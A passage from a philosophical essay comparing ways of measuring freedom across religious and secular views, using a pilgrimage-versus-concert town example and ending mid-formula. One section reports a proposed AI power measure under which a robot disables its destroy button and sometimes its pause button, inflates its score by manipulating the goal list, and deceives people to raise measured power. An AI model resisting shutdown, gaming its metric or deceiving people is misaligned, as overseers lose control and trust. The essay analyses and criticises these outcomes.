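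Pattanaik and Xu rank all single-option sets equally, and neutrality between goals extends this to goals that a person may fail to attain. A town where the pilgrimage is certain and the concert impossible must rank equally with one where the concert is certain and the pilgrimage impossible. The believer can object as she did to counting events, and a defender can give the same reply.

Two of the axioms marked as mostly structural also have opponents. Independence leads to a plain sum, in which a goal adds the same amount even if it closely resembles goals the person can already attain. People who value variety will want such a goal to add less. Steiner would reject the axiom about unreachable goals, because his ratio falls whenever other people prevent one more action.

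The preference for reliability is intuitive, since someone who can choose between two certain outcomes seems more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results. With ζ = 2, the first person scores 1 bit. The second can attain four goals with a probability of 0.5 each, and so scores log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would score 1 bit.

But the axiom also favours goals that are already easy to attain. Suppose the roads are bad, so that a resident who sets out for the shrine arrives with probability 0.6, and one who sets out for the fair with probability 0.8. The council moves some repairmen from the shrine road to the fair road, which changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.9. The sum of squares rises from 1.00 to 1.06, so everyone's measured power goes up. Although the axiom doesn't refer to particular goals, a council that uses it in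 a country where pilgrims are few and their roads neglected has a reason to neglect those roads further.

The ranking also depends on the size of the exponent ζ. If ζ is 2, a person with four goals at 0.6 each scores 0.53 bits and ranks above someone with a single certain goal, who scores 0. If ζ is 3, she scores −0.21 bits and ranks below them. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2, mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With k goals that exclude one another, a person who can bring about any of them scores log₂ k bits. If chance picks one of the k with equal probability, whatever she does, she scores −log₂ k. They interpret the first case as the person having all the power and the second as nature having all of it. The symmetry is elegant, but it is no reason to accept 2 for someone who thinks reliability should count for more.

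Delay invariance means that if all of two people's goals are delayed equally, the more powerful person stays more powerful. Together with the earlier axioms, it implies that the calculation must raise each capability to a fixed exponent. Additivity then leads to the logarithm, which doesn't affect how one person's situations rank.

For several people, Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers into

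P = −log₂ (the sum of 2^(−ξ × I) over all people),

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and two residents have 1 bit each, so that P is 0. If one of them loses her only choice and falls to 0 bits, no increase in the other's power can bring P back to 0. Two other people could outweigh her loss, for example if both of them rose from 1 bit to 3. With ξ = 3, even seven others starting at 1 bit could not outweigh it. This answers the question that Yang and colleagues left open about whose empowerment an assistant should put first. The answer is neutral between the pilgrim and the merchant, but not between an egalitarian and someone who wants the largest total.

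The axioms allow three kinds of formula for power over time and three for power under uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham choose the ones that give the robot the incentives they want: to avoid large swings in power from year to year and to reduce uncertainty. They call six parameters of the finished measure "normative": ζ, ξ, two discount factors (one for the person and one for the robot), and one parameter each for aversion to inequality over time and aversion to uncertainty. They also say that some of their axioms, especially those about inequality, may seem extreme. The measure is value-free once someone has set the six parameters, but it is not value-independent, and Heitzig and Potham don't claim that it is.

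### Which goals are on the list?

The axioms give rules for combining goals but hardly restrict which goals to include. Suppose the world has only ten possible final states. One designer might treat each single state as a goal, while another treats every set of states as a goal, reasoning that a person might want any of them.

Ten states form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, including the empty set. A person can attain a set if it contains at least one state that she can reach. If she can reach two states, she can't attain the 2⁸ = 256 sets made up only of the other eight, which leaves 768. If she can reach four, she can't attain 2⁶ = 64 sets, which leaves 960.

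| States she can choose between | Power if only single states are goals | Power if every set is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits (1 goal) | 9.00 bits (512 goals) |
| 2 | 1 bit (2 goals) | 9.58 bits (768 goals) |
| 4 | 2 bits (4 goals) | 9.91 bits (960 goals) |
| 10 | 3.32 bits (10 goals) | 10.00 bits (1,023 goals) |

On the longer list, doubling the number of reachable states from two to four adds only a third of a bit. Someone with no choice has 9 bits, because whatever happens to her fulfils half of all the goals, and someone with complete choice has just 1 bit more.

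The two lists rank these four situations in the same order, but the choice of list can still change a decision about several people. Suppose a council can let one resident choose between two states and another among nine, or let each choose among three. With ξ = 1 and single-state goals, the unequal arrangement wins, with a P of 0.71 against 0.58. If every set of states is a goal, the equal arrangement wins by 8.81 to 8.78, even though the council's view of inequality is the same.

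In 2025 Heitzig and Potham rejected single-state goals as "implausibly specific" for complicated environments, and noted that a list of such goals works badly when someone describes the world in finer detail. They suggested using a partition instead, which puts each state in exactly one block. A person with no choice then attains one goal and correctly scores 0 bits. But someone has to choose the blocks, and giving each of the priest's four rites its own block would again put town A ahead of town B.

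The 2026 version requires only that the goals on the list cover every state. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. They offer the option of making every state in the robot's model of the world a goal, which avoids choosing among goals. But whoever builds the model then has to choose which states it contains. If the model records the second at which a resident arrives, the watches that gave town B's residents 12.8 bits of empowerment will also give them 12.8 bits of power.

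They hope to derive the goals from what large language models have learned about people's goals in general, so that the robot needs no data about any individual. Such a list would probably have the most entries for goals that people write about often and in many versions. It might not include the goal of the resident who walks the pilgrims' road to draw lichens.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising the measure can raise the score by manipulating the choice of goals. Suppose the robot has some influence over the list of goals and replaces "attend the fair" with forty goals, one for each stall. Town B's score rises from 1 bit to 5.4 bits, although its residents can do nothing new.

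### What a robot would do with the measure

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid. A locked door separated a simulated person from the square she wanted to reach, and only a robot could open the door. The robot had no information about which square she wanted, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how she would head for each square, and then learned its own policy, with her power as its reward. ζ was 2, ξ was 1 and both discount factors were 0.99. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way.

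The result shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions without guessing the person's goal. It doesn't show that this measure works better than others, because there was no comparison, and a robot maximising the person's empowerment would also have had a reason to open the door. Nobody in the grid wanted the door shut. If someone behind it had wanted to be left alone, the measure would have missed that goal, because it counts only squares a person can reach.

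The 2026 paper derives further behaviour mathematically from very simple models. One result concerns the length of menus. Suppose a person chooses among k options, each of which attains a different goal, and picks the one she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). The number β represents how well she chooses. Longer menus contain more goals but lead to more mistakes, and her power is greatest when

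k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will avoid overwhelming people, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. The best menu is still surprisingly long. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, it has 19 options, and a person choosing from it picks the wrong one 47% of the time. With five options she would be right 83% of the time, but her power would be 1.80 bits instead of 2.40. If ζ is 3, the best menu has about ten options. Someone who wants to get the option she intends will probably prefer the shorter menu, and the robot's choice of 19 reflects the judgement in ζ about how much reliability is worth.

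Another result concerns when the robot should ask for confirmation. A person orders it to do A or B, and at each step she gives the wrong answer with a probability of 0.1. If her answers disagree, they start again. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, her capability for either goal is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks back once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. This assumes that the robot's objective includes only her present power. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had calculated that the robot would ask twice, because they did not discount the final, successful round. Few people would mind either answer, but the difference shows that the robot's behaviour depends directly on how delay is discounted.

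The robot's own off switch is more contentious. Suppose the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, and that the person has less power when it isn't helping her. Each working button adds a goal she can attain, but she loses the robot's help temporarily if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it. Heitzig and Potham find that for most parameter values the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It disables the pause button too if it expects her to use it too often or if she depends on it too much. In their numerical example, her baseline power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without, and the robot lets her pause it only if it estimates that her chance of doing so at any step is below about one in eleven.

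This is hardly neutral towards someone who wants to live without such a robot. If all goals count equally, getting rid of the robot is one goal among a hundred, even if her religion forbids her to keep it. She is also less likely to have a working pause button the more likely she is to use it. Heitzig and Potham say this is not clearly undesirable, since the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power by their measure, but that defence depends on already accepting the measure.

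In a similar case from the 2025 supplement, a person can attain 100 goals, and the robot can give her a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. With a discount factor of 0.99, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the robot will hand over the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve, but the calculation uses only the number of goals she would lose. A monk who wants to take an irrevocable vow would also give up nearly all of his goals, so a robot that controlled access to the monastery would have the same reason to keep him out.

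The robot might also deceive people. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people can each cooperate or defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector is certain to attain her goal and the cooperator attains his with probability 1/3. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4, and if both defect, with probability 1/6. When both hold correct beliefs about each other, one defects and the other cooperates. If the robot makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises P from about −3.3 to −1.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for gaps between what people believe about one another and what they do. Without such a penalty, the measure leaves out the objection that lying is wrong even when it helps, because it depends only on what is likely to happen.

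### Weighting goals by what people probably want

A robot that spends as much effort on goals nobody has as on goals everybody has will not be very helpful. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest that the robot start out ignorant of a person's goals and gradually learn about them. It would weight each goal in the sum by the probability that the person has it, rather than counting all goals equally. By changing how quickly the robot learns and forgets, a designer could move it anywhere between an agent that only empowers people and an assistant that only helps them get what they want.

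Suppose that after some years the robot estimates a probability of 0.8 that the believer wants the pilgrimage, and 0.1 each for the concert and the fair. Her weighted sum is 0.8 in town A and 0.2 in town B. For the secular resident, the probabilities are 0.1 for the pilgrimage, 0.6 for the concert and 0.3 for the fair, so the weighted sum is 0.1 in town A and 0.9 in town B. The plain sum ranked town B higher for both residents, but the weighted sum ranks town A higher for the believer. The weights also measure how likely a person is to have a goal, not how much it matters to her. A goal that she probably has but hardly cares about counts for more than one that she probably lacks but would give her life for if she had it.

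As the robot becomes certain of a person's goal, the measure turns into the best-member measure, with a reward of 1 for attaining that goal and 0 for anything else. The council could then cancel every event except her favourite without reducing her power. The problem of the contented slave also returns, because a robot that can influence what people want can raise their scores by steering them towards easily attained goals. It has no incentive to do this when the list of goals and their weights are fixed. Slow learning would limit the damage, because the slave's goal of leaving would keep some weight for years after he stopped showing any sign of it.

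Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. In the 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that divides an even number of coins between two people. Each of the world's many features is settled by a coin toss unless someone pays one coin to set it as she likes. Goals specify some of these features, and vaguer goals specify fewer. The robot should split the coins equally if all goals have the same weight, if vaguer goals have more, and even if a goal's weight doubles with each feature it specifies. In this example, however, both people have the same goals and weights, and each coin buys them the same things. The believer and the secular resident have different goals, and a coin that sets the concert programme doesn't help repair the road to the shrine.

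## Standards that different moral and religious views could share

Whoever lists the goals for a measure like Heitzig and Potham's can leave out goals that matter to someone's religion. Several philosophers and economists accept that a measure of freedom needs some values, and they look for ones that people with different moral and religious views could share. A measure based on such values would not be value-free, but it might still be neutral between a religious believer, a secular resident and a wool merchant.

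### What a reasonable person might prefer

Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, proposed judging an option set by the preferences that reasonable people might have in the agent's position, whether or not the agent has them. An option is *significant* in a set if at least one of these preferences ranks it above every other option. The concert is significant in {concert, fair}, because a reasonable person could prefer it to the fair. If town B adds an afternoon in the stocks, that option is insignificant, because no reasonable person would rank it first.

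Jones and Sugden then considered two principles: adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one makes no difference. Together, these principles explain why adding the stocks as an option doesn't make anybody freer, without relying on one person's tastes. But if every reasonable person prefers the concert to the stocks, the principles conflict with the axiom that all single-option sets offer equal freedom, which Jones and Sugden had stated eight years before Pattanaik and Xu.

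- The concert is significant when added to the stocks, so {concert, stocks} ≻ {stocks}.
- Neither single option gives anyone a choice, so {stocks} ~ {concert}.
- The stocks are insignificant when added to the concert, so {concert} ~ {concert, stocks}.

By transitivity, {concert, stocks} offers more freedom than itself. The same contradiction arises whenever all reasonable people prefer one option to another, so anyone who uses the idea of significance has to give up one of the three principles.

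Sen would give up the indifference axiom, but Sugden argued in 1998 that Mill's followers have reason to doubt the principle about significant options instead. If choosing is valuable because it develops our faculties, a choice is valuable only if it requires some thought, and choosing between a good apple and a rotten one requires none. Someone with three options, none obviously the best, may have to think hard. If she gains a fourth that is plainly better, she no longer has to, so she may have less of the kind of freedom Mill valued.

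Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, derived counting rules from the preferences a reasonable person might have. One rule counts the options in a set that come first, or tie for first, in at least one of these preferences. If each of the three difficult options comes first for somebody, they score 3, and adding the excellent fourth, which every reasonable person ranks first, cuts the score to 1. Another rule compares two sets directly, using the same count but leaving out any option that every reasonable person would rank below something in the other set. The set of four beats the set of three by 1 to 0 under this rule.

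Here are the second rule's results for the two towns, assuming the believer would slightly prefer the concert to the fair.

| Whose preferences count as reasonable | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| The believer's | 1 | 0 |
| The secular resident's | 0 | 1 |
| Both of theirs | 1 | 1 |
| Both of theirs and the merchant's | 1 | 2 |

Someone therefore has to decide who is reasonable. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, list three ways to interpret the set of admitted preferences. It could contain one person's different points of view, the preferences of everyone in her society, or all the preferences a reasonable person might conceivably have.

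The first interpretation again gives each resident her own ranking of the towns. The second could be applied using a survey, but it makes a person's freedom depend on her neighbours' tastes. If everyone else in town A is devout and the council ignores one eccentric, banning concerts would take away nothing significant. The third avoids this, but it needs the agreed account of reasonableness that Costella found missing. The priest of town A may think that no reasonable person who understood pilgrimages would prefer a concert, while the secular resident may think that no reasonable person would walk all day to touch a saint's bone. A council that rejects both opinions relies on its own view that reasonable people can disagree about religion, which many believers share but the priest does not.

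Counting can also produce a circular ranking. The rule that Costella applied to Bob's careers pools two sets of options and counts how many from each are essential in the pool. Suppose an option is essential when some reasonable person would put it first. One town offers a concert, another offers three open rehearsals, and a third offers a pilgrimage and a fair. Every reasonable person prefers the concert to any rehearsal, but their tastes otherwise vary. The rehearsals then beat the pilgrimage and the fair by 3 to 2, the pilgrimage and the fair beat the concert by 2 to 1, and the concert beats the rehearsals by 1 to 0. Puppe and Xu give an abstract example with this structure and show that their rule ranks sets consistently only under very restrictive conditions.

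### Goods that serve many plans of life

John Rawls asked what people need to carry out their plans rather than which options they would choose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined *primary goods* as things a rational person is presumed to want whatever else she wants. They include basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. The pilgrim and the merchant both need money for the journey and permission to travel. The two towns tie if their residents have equal amounts of these goods. Town B would score lower if its council banned pilgrimages, but the lack of a nearby shrine would not by itself lower its score.

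Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods are not equally useful for every plan of life. Money and legal rights help a person who pursues her own projects more than they help someone whose way of life depends on a whole community sharing it. Rawls could answer that nobody has to use these goods, and a monk can indeed give away his income. But a devout village can't avoid the effects of its neighbours' wealth, such as a market that draws its young people to the city. Rawls later accepted that no just state could be neutral in its effects on different ways of life, and claimed only that it could be neutral in its aims.

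In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls changed the argument for primary goods, defining them as what people need as free and equal citizens, whatever their religion or philosophy. He hoped that citizens would reach an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different doctrines support the same political principles, each for moral reasons of their own. A believer might support freedom of worship because she thinks God wants only willing worshippers, and a secular resident because he values autonomy. A merchant who supports it only because religious riots are bad for trade would not belong to the consensus, since he might change his mind if persecution became profitable.

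Rawls expected this consensus only among reasonable doctrines. Roughly, people are reasonable if they offer others fair terms of cooperation, accept that careful thinkers will keep disagreeing about religion, and do not use the state to suppress doctrines they reject. This is a more definite test than asking what a reasonable person might prefer to do on a feast day. The priest can pass it while believing concerts are worthless, provided he doesn't try to ban them. But someone who thinks the state has a duty to enforce the true religion fails because of that belief, so the standard is not neutral towards him.

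Sen raised a different objection, that two people with the same rights and income may be able to do very different things with them. If the pilgrims' road has steps, a resident in a wheelchair can't reach the shrine on an income that would be enough for someone else. Sen proposed comparing people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Rawls worried that choosing which capabilities matter would commit the state to one view of the good life. Sen replied that a capability set contains many ways of living, and that comparing such sets does not require everyone to live the same way.

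Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities, but Martha Nussbaum proposed one with ten headings, including bodily health, emotions, play and affiliation with other people. She hoped that it, too, could gain an overlapping consensus. To make room for different religions, she asked governments to secure capabilities without requiring anyone to exercise them. Someone who fasts during a religious festival goes hungry, as a starving person does, but still has the capability to eat well.

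The item religious critics contest most is practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on how to live. A community that values obedience may not want its children to learn to question everything. Nussbaum could reply that an adult may use her practical reason to join a convent and obey its rules for the rest of her life. That reply addresses adults who choose obedience, but it is less help to parents who believe that an education in questioning will itself draw children away from the faith. These parents would have to accept that the ability to question matters more than the security of their tradition, which is one of the things in dispute.

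In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2024), Alex John London and Hoda Heidari use the capability approach to define when an AI system meaningfully benefits the people it affects. The system must improve their ability to advance their own life plans and well-being while respecting their fundamental rights. London and Heidari contrast this with unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. An assistant that tricked the believer into preferring the fair would therefore fail the standard, even if she was satisfied afterwards. Much of what counts as a benefit to her depends on her own life plan, but someone still has to decide which rights are fundamental.

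### Ranking only what every view agrees on

A council could also avoid choosing a common list of goods, and compare option sets only where all the admitted views agree. Foster calls the resulting relation *effective freedom*. In symbols,

S ≽ T if and only if, for every admitted view i, the best option in S is at least as good as the best option in T according to i.

S offers strictly more freedom if at least one view also ranks its best option strictly higher. Unlike an average over views, this rule doesn't require weights or a common scale.

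The believer ranks town A above town B, and the secular resident ranks B above A, so the rule leaves the two towns unranked. A third town that offers a pilgrimage and a concert ranks above both, because the believer considers it as good as A and better than B, and the secular resident considers it as good as B and better than A.

Two views can agree that one set of options is better than another even when they rank the options themselves in opposite orders. In an example from Foster, a woman called Kamala chooses films by how many dance scenes and fight scenes they contain. On some nights she wants dancing and no fighting, and on others the reverse, so her two rankings of four films are opposites. But on either kind of night, she ranks the pair made up of the most dance-heavy film and the most fight-heavy one above the pair made up of the other two, because the first pair always contains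 her favourite.

However, the rule leaves many sets unranked, and the number grows as the council admits more views. The three feast-day events form seven non-empty option sets, which make 21 pairs.

| Admitted views | Pairs the rule can compare |
|---|---|
| The believer's | 21 |
| The believer's and the secular resident's | 16 |
| Those two and the merchant's | 12 |

Once the council admits the merchant's ranking, the third town no longer ranks above town B, because he wants the fair. In each of the 12 remaining comparisons, one set contains everything in the other, so the comparison can be made without consulting the three creeds. With ten options and every possible ranking of them admitted, the rule can compare only about 11% of pairs of sets.

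Arrow thought that a concept of freedom has to rank all option sets to be of practical use. That seems too strong, since the rule is useful to a council in town B that can add a pilgrimage without cancelling anything. But most decisions involve a loss for somebody. If the council has to cancel the fair to add the pilgrimage, the merchant's objection is enough to leave the change unranked.

Foster suggests filling the gaps by counting the options that each set effectively includes. A set effectively includes an option, whether or not that option is available, if every admitted view finds something in the set at least as good. With the believer's and the secular resident's views, town A effectively includes only the pilgrimage, while town B effectively includes the concert and the fair, so town B ranks higher by 2 to 1. This method never contradicts a comparison on which the views agree. But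 where they disagree, the result depends on counting, so the priest could put town A ahead by dividing the pilgrimage into four rites.

Sen proposed a stricter rule, under which S offers at least as much freedom as T only if a single option in S is at least as good as everything in T according to every view. By this rule, the town with a pilgrimage and a concert does not even offer as much freedom as itself, since neither event is best for both residents. Foster explains that the rule makes more sense for a person who must choose before she learns which of her possible preferences she will have. She can't pick the concert in one case and the pilgrimage in the other.

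In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) start from aspects of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility, instead of whole moral or religious views. They score each option on every aspect. One set of options dominates another if, for each option in the second set, the first contains one that scores at least as well on every aspect. For finite sets, this holds exactly when all views that favor more of each aspect agree that the first set is at least as good as the second.

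Suppose we score the events for devotion and enjoyment, giving the pilgrimage (9, 2), the concert (1, 8) and the fair (1, 5). Neither town dominates the other. Within town B, the concert dominates the fair, and Fayard and colleagues assume that a dominated option adds no freedom, just as permission to hop to work on one leg adds nothing for someone who can walk. The council could then cancel the fair without making anyone less free. The merchant will object that the scores leave out trade. If we add trade as a third aspect, and the fair scores 9 on it and the concert 0, the concert no longer dominates the fair. The rule also assumes that more enjoyment is always better, which excludes the view of an ascetic who thinks that enjoyment distracts people from God.

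Dominance also leaves some sets unranked. Fayard and colleagues compare three sets of options, where each option has two scores. The first set contains only (10, 3), the second contains eight options running from (1, 8) to (8, 1), and the third contains (2, 10) and (5, 5). None dominates another. If a person values an option by adding its two scores, and judges each set by its best option, the sets score 13, 9 and 12. At the opposite extreme, a person counts as free to reach a level of well-being only if she can reach it by every possible combination of scores, and this standard reverses the order. Fayard and colleagues propose a compromise weighted by how much a person cares about having the best option and how much about having a range. This compromise ranks the sets, but it relies on the judgements that dominance was meant to avoid.

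### Letting the views vote or bargain

Residents who can't agree on a standard might still agree on a procedure. If each resident votes for the town that is freer by their own standard, the believer's and the secular resident's votes cancel out, and the merchant's vote puts town B ahead. People who disagree about God often accept such votes, which is an advantage over asking a philosopher to decide who is reasonable. But someone must first decide who may vote and, as with averaging, whether to count people or creeds. Equal votes also give a mild liking for concerts the same weight as a belief that salvation is at stake.

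A majority may not produce a consistent ranking either. Suppose three towns each offer one event, and three voters rank the events as follows: pilgrimage, concert, fair; concert, fair, pilgrimage; fair, pilgrimage, concert. The pilgrimage beats the concert, the concert beats the fair, and the fair beats the pilgrimage, each by two votes to one. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, no rule for combining people's rankings can always give a consistent result while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two alternatives only by how people rank those two, and not making one person a dictator.

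Bargaining can reflect how much people care without requiring a common scale. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. Suppose the believer and the secular resident must agree on one of the two towns for the day or stay at home, which is worth 0 to both. The product is 10 × 1 = 10 for town A and 1 × 8 = 8 for town B, so town A wins. Multiplying the secular resident's numbers by ten multiplies both products by ten, so town A still wins.

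The result depends instead on the fallback. If a day at home is worth 0.5 to the secular resident, the products become 10 × 0.5 = 5 and 1 × 7.5 = 7.5, and town B wins. He does better because he has less to lose by refusing a deal. Anyone who calls the bargain fair must therefore think the fallbacks are fair, and that would be hard to say if the believer's fallback was poor because the council had taken her land.

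A bargain also settles what to do, which can differ from measuring freedom. If the two residents could agree on a lottery and both fallbacks were worth 0, Nash's method would send them to town A with a probability of about 52%. Both might accept this as a fair way to choose where to spend the day. But neither would have a reason to conclude that the towns offer nearly equal freedom, just as a believer who loses a vote doesn't have to conclude that she was wrong about which town is freer.

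### Freedom as the ability to do good

Under all these proposals, people could become freer by gaining an option that one religion regards as sinful. Some religious traditions reject this. In the early fifth century, Augustine contrasted Adam's freedom, which was the ability not to sin, with the greater freedom of the blessed in heaven, who cannot sin. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that the ability to choose between good things is part of the perfection of freedom, but the ability to turn away from our true end is a defect in it. He concluded that angels who cannot sin are freer than we are.

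The Belgian Dominican Servais Pinckaers developed this idea in *The Sources of Christian Ethics* (1985). He contrasted *freedom of indifference*, the power to choose between contraries such as good and evil, with *freedom for excellence*, the power to act well. Anyone can strike piano keys at random, but only someone who has practised is free to play a sonata, and the ability to play wrong notes is not part of that freedom. Similarly, a person becomes freer by acquiring virtues and gains no freedom from the ability to lie or steal.

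One could try to turn this into a measure by counting only the good options in a set. Adding the stocks or a drunken brawl would not change the score, while adding a day of nursing the sick would raise it. But this would capture only part of Pinckaers's idea. Two residents of town A have the same options, yet one may have the patience to complete the pilgrimage in a prayerful spirit while the other gives up early. On Pinckaers's view the first is freer, so a measure would have to include her character as well as her options. It would also need an account of what is good, so it would openly favor some creeds over others.

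A liberal can reply that "freedom" can mean either what other people leave us free to do or mastery of oneself. Pinckaers could accept a count of the first as a correct description of how much people interfere with one another, while denying that it measures anything worth calling freedom. This removes much of the apparent contradiction, but the liberal measure is still not neutral about what freedom is, because Carter's reason for not calling the Stoic's inner liberation "freedom" was an ethical one.

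The older view's political consequences are also less alarming than they might seem. Aquinas thought that human law should forbid mainly the serious vices that harm others, rather than every vice. The Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 that people have a right to be free from coercion in religion, even if they neglect their duty to seek the truth. A Catholic can therefore hold that a sinful option adds nothing to a person's freedom and also that the state must not take that option away. She and the secular resident share a reason to oppose a ban, though they would measure its effect differently.

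### The option to leave one's religion

The disagreement is sharpest when the added option is leaving the religion. Suppose town A bans its residents from renouncing their faith, and the council then repeals the ban. The residents' option set grows from {remain} to {remain, leave}.

When we judge sets of options by the preferences a reasonable person might have, the repeal increases freedom if at least one of those preferences ranks leaving first. If we use the preferences of actual residents, some resident must want to leave. Under the ban, she has good reason to hide that wish, so a survey could find no such person and lead us to conclude that the ban reduces nobody's freedom. If we use the preferences of an ideally reasonable person, the priest and the secular resident will again disagree about who is reasonable.

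Rawls held that liberty of conscience is a basic liberty and that the law must not treat apostasy as a crime. Aquinas thought that people who had never accepted the Christian faith should not be forced to do so, but that apostates could be compelled to keep their promise. Rawls's standard therefore conflicts with Aquinas's view, though no longer with the Catholic Church's. Under a capability measure, a legal right to leave a religion is not enough. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. Those children could legally leave the community as adults, but critics worry that a shorter education makes it harder for them to live outside it.

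The agreement-only rule appears to solve the problem. Suppose a strict believer values remaining at 10 and leaving at −1,000. Her best option is worth 10 both before and after the repeal, so she ranks the two sets equally. A doubter who would rather leave has a better best option after the repeal. Nobody's best option gets worse, so the rule ranks {remain, leave} above {remain}, and the strict believer does not have to approve of leaving. The rule can therefore accommodate a tradition in which a sinful option adds no freedom.

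But it cannot accommodate a tradition in which such an option *reduces* freedom, as one might argue from Augustine's praise of being unable to sin. The calculation assumes that a set is as good as its best member, so an extra option can never make it worse. A person who fears temptation rejects that assumption. If the council accepts her ranking of the sets as she states it, {remain} comes first for her and last for the doubter, and the rule can no longer compare the sets. If the council instead scores each set by its best member, it overrules her before looking for agreement.

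If a measure of freedom counts only good options, its result depends on which religion is true. A missionary using it would conclude that people gain freedom when they are allowed to convert to his religion, but not when they are allowed to leave it for another.

If the question were put to a vote, the doubter's neighbours could decide by a large majority that she had lost no freedom. Bargaining protects her better, but only if she can refuse a bad deal. Unless she may leave the faith when the talks fail, she has to accept whatever terms the others offer for staying. Someone must therefore decide whether she is free to leave before the bargaining can begin.

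## Whether the amount of freedom is separate from its worth

When town A repeals its ban on leaving the faith, the strict believer and the doubter disagree about whether the new option is worth having, but they can still agree that residents may now do something they could not do before. Every neutral measure relies on people being able to agree in this way about how much freedom someone has while they disagree about its worth. Whether they can depends on what "how much" means and on what counts as taking a freedom away.

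### From value to amount

Suppose the council of town B replaces two events, each worth 5 to a resident, with a single event worth 10. If we measure her freedom by adding up the worth of her options, the total stays at 10, even though she has one fewer option. Carter (1999), in *A measure of freedom*, rejects value-weighted totals for this kind of reason. If freedom has non-specific value, that value depends on how much freedom someone has, which a weighted total doesn't show.

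Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka went further, concluding that if a claim about overall freedom only adds up the worth of particular freedoms, we could discuss those freedoms directly and stop talking about overall freedom. In the interview by Carter and Costella, Carter accepts this point about value-weighted measures, but replies that Dworkin and Kymlicka considered no other kind. He agrees that it is useful to know how much someone's freedom is worth in terms of other goods, but objects that calling this number a measure of freedom hides how much freedom the person has, which also matters.

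Carter's argument requires freedom to be valuable as such. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* tests this premise with two contented Communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where Communism is the only way of life open to him, while Rose lives in New York and could choose any of ten. The example assumes that only Communism is worthwhile. Many people would say that Rose has the better life, and since the two differ only in their options, freedom seems to add value of its own. But if it does, enough worthless options should outweigh a worthwhile one. If each option adds 1 for freedom and Communism adds another 20 for its own worth, Vasilij scores 21, and a person with 22 worthless options is better off. The paper calls this result the "liberal repugnant conclusion". It proposes instead that freedom only enables a freely chosen activity to have its full value.

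The repugnant conclusion follows only if every further option keeps adding to the value of freedom. A defender of non-specific value can say that more freedom is better, other things being equal, up to some high level. If the value of freedom could never exceed 15, no number of worthless options would outweigh Vasilij's 21. The objection also does not refute the measure itself, because the paper accepts a simplified version of Carter's account of how to measure freedom. Someone could have a certain amount of freedom even if having it were worth nothing.

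One could also accept that choice is valuable for its own sake but deny that its value depends only on its amount. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) sets out conditions that should hold if freedom of choice has such value. One is that the value does not increase when someone gains an option that every rational person must like less than the options she already has. An afternoon in the stocks takes up space and time, so it adds to Carter's total, but under this condition it adds nothing to the value of choosing. Carter could answer that freedom of choice differs from freedom, as he does for people with a single option. Or he could say that even the stocks add a little value, which is less strange if people might be wrong about almost anything.

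### More apples and better apples

Garnett defends the separation between amount and worth by imagining two people who compare their bags of apples. One has ten bruised apples of the same kind, and the other has four perfect apples of four kinds. The second bag is more varied and more valuable, but it would be a mistake to say that it therefore contains more apples. Which person is better placed with respect to apples is a further question, and the answer depends on why they want them, since the ten bruised apples are better for making cider and the four perfect ones are better for a tasting.

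Garnett thinks that writers on freedom often confuse being well placed with respect to freedom with having more of it. Sen found it absurd to separate the "extent of our freedom" from our preferences, and Sugden has proposed using preferences to measure the "amount of opportunity" in an option set. Garnett would rather describe what Sen and Sugden discuss as a person's position with respect to liberty, and use "amount" only for the quantity.

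The comparison works well because apples are already separate units. Options can be divided in different ways; the priest of town A, for example, can list one pilgrimage as four rites. Even with apples, "more" can mean a higher number or a greater weight, since four large apples can outweigh ten small ones. We have to decide which we want to know, but we can do that without judging how good the apples are.

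### Kramer's multipliers

In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Matthew Kramer holds that a person's overall freedom depends on both the physical extent of the actions open to her and how valuable her particular freedoms are. His measure therefore starts from physical extent and then applies evaluative multipliers. He does agree with Carter about particular freedoms. The Cambridge law faculty's page *Professor Matthew Kramer* summarises his view that whether someone has a particular freedom is a matter of fact, which we can check without any evaluation.

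A simplified version shows what the multipliers do. Suppose that each event counts as one action, that town A has banned the concert and the fair, and that town B has closed the road to the shrine. Give the pilgrimage a multiplier of m and the other events a multiplier of 1, and apply these to both the free and the prevented actions. By Kramer's formula F² / (F + U), the scores are

- town A: m² / (m + 2)
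- town B: 4 / (m + 2)

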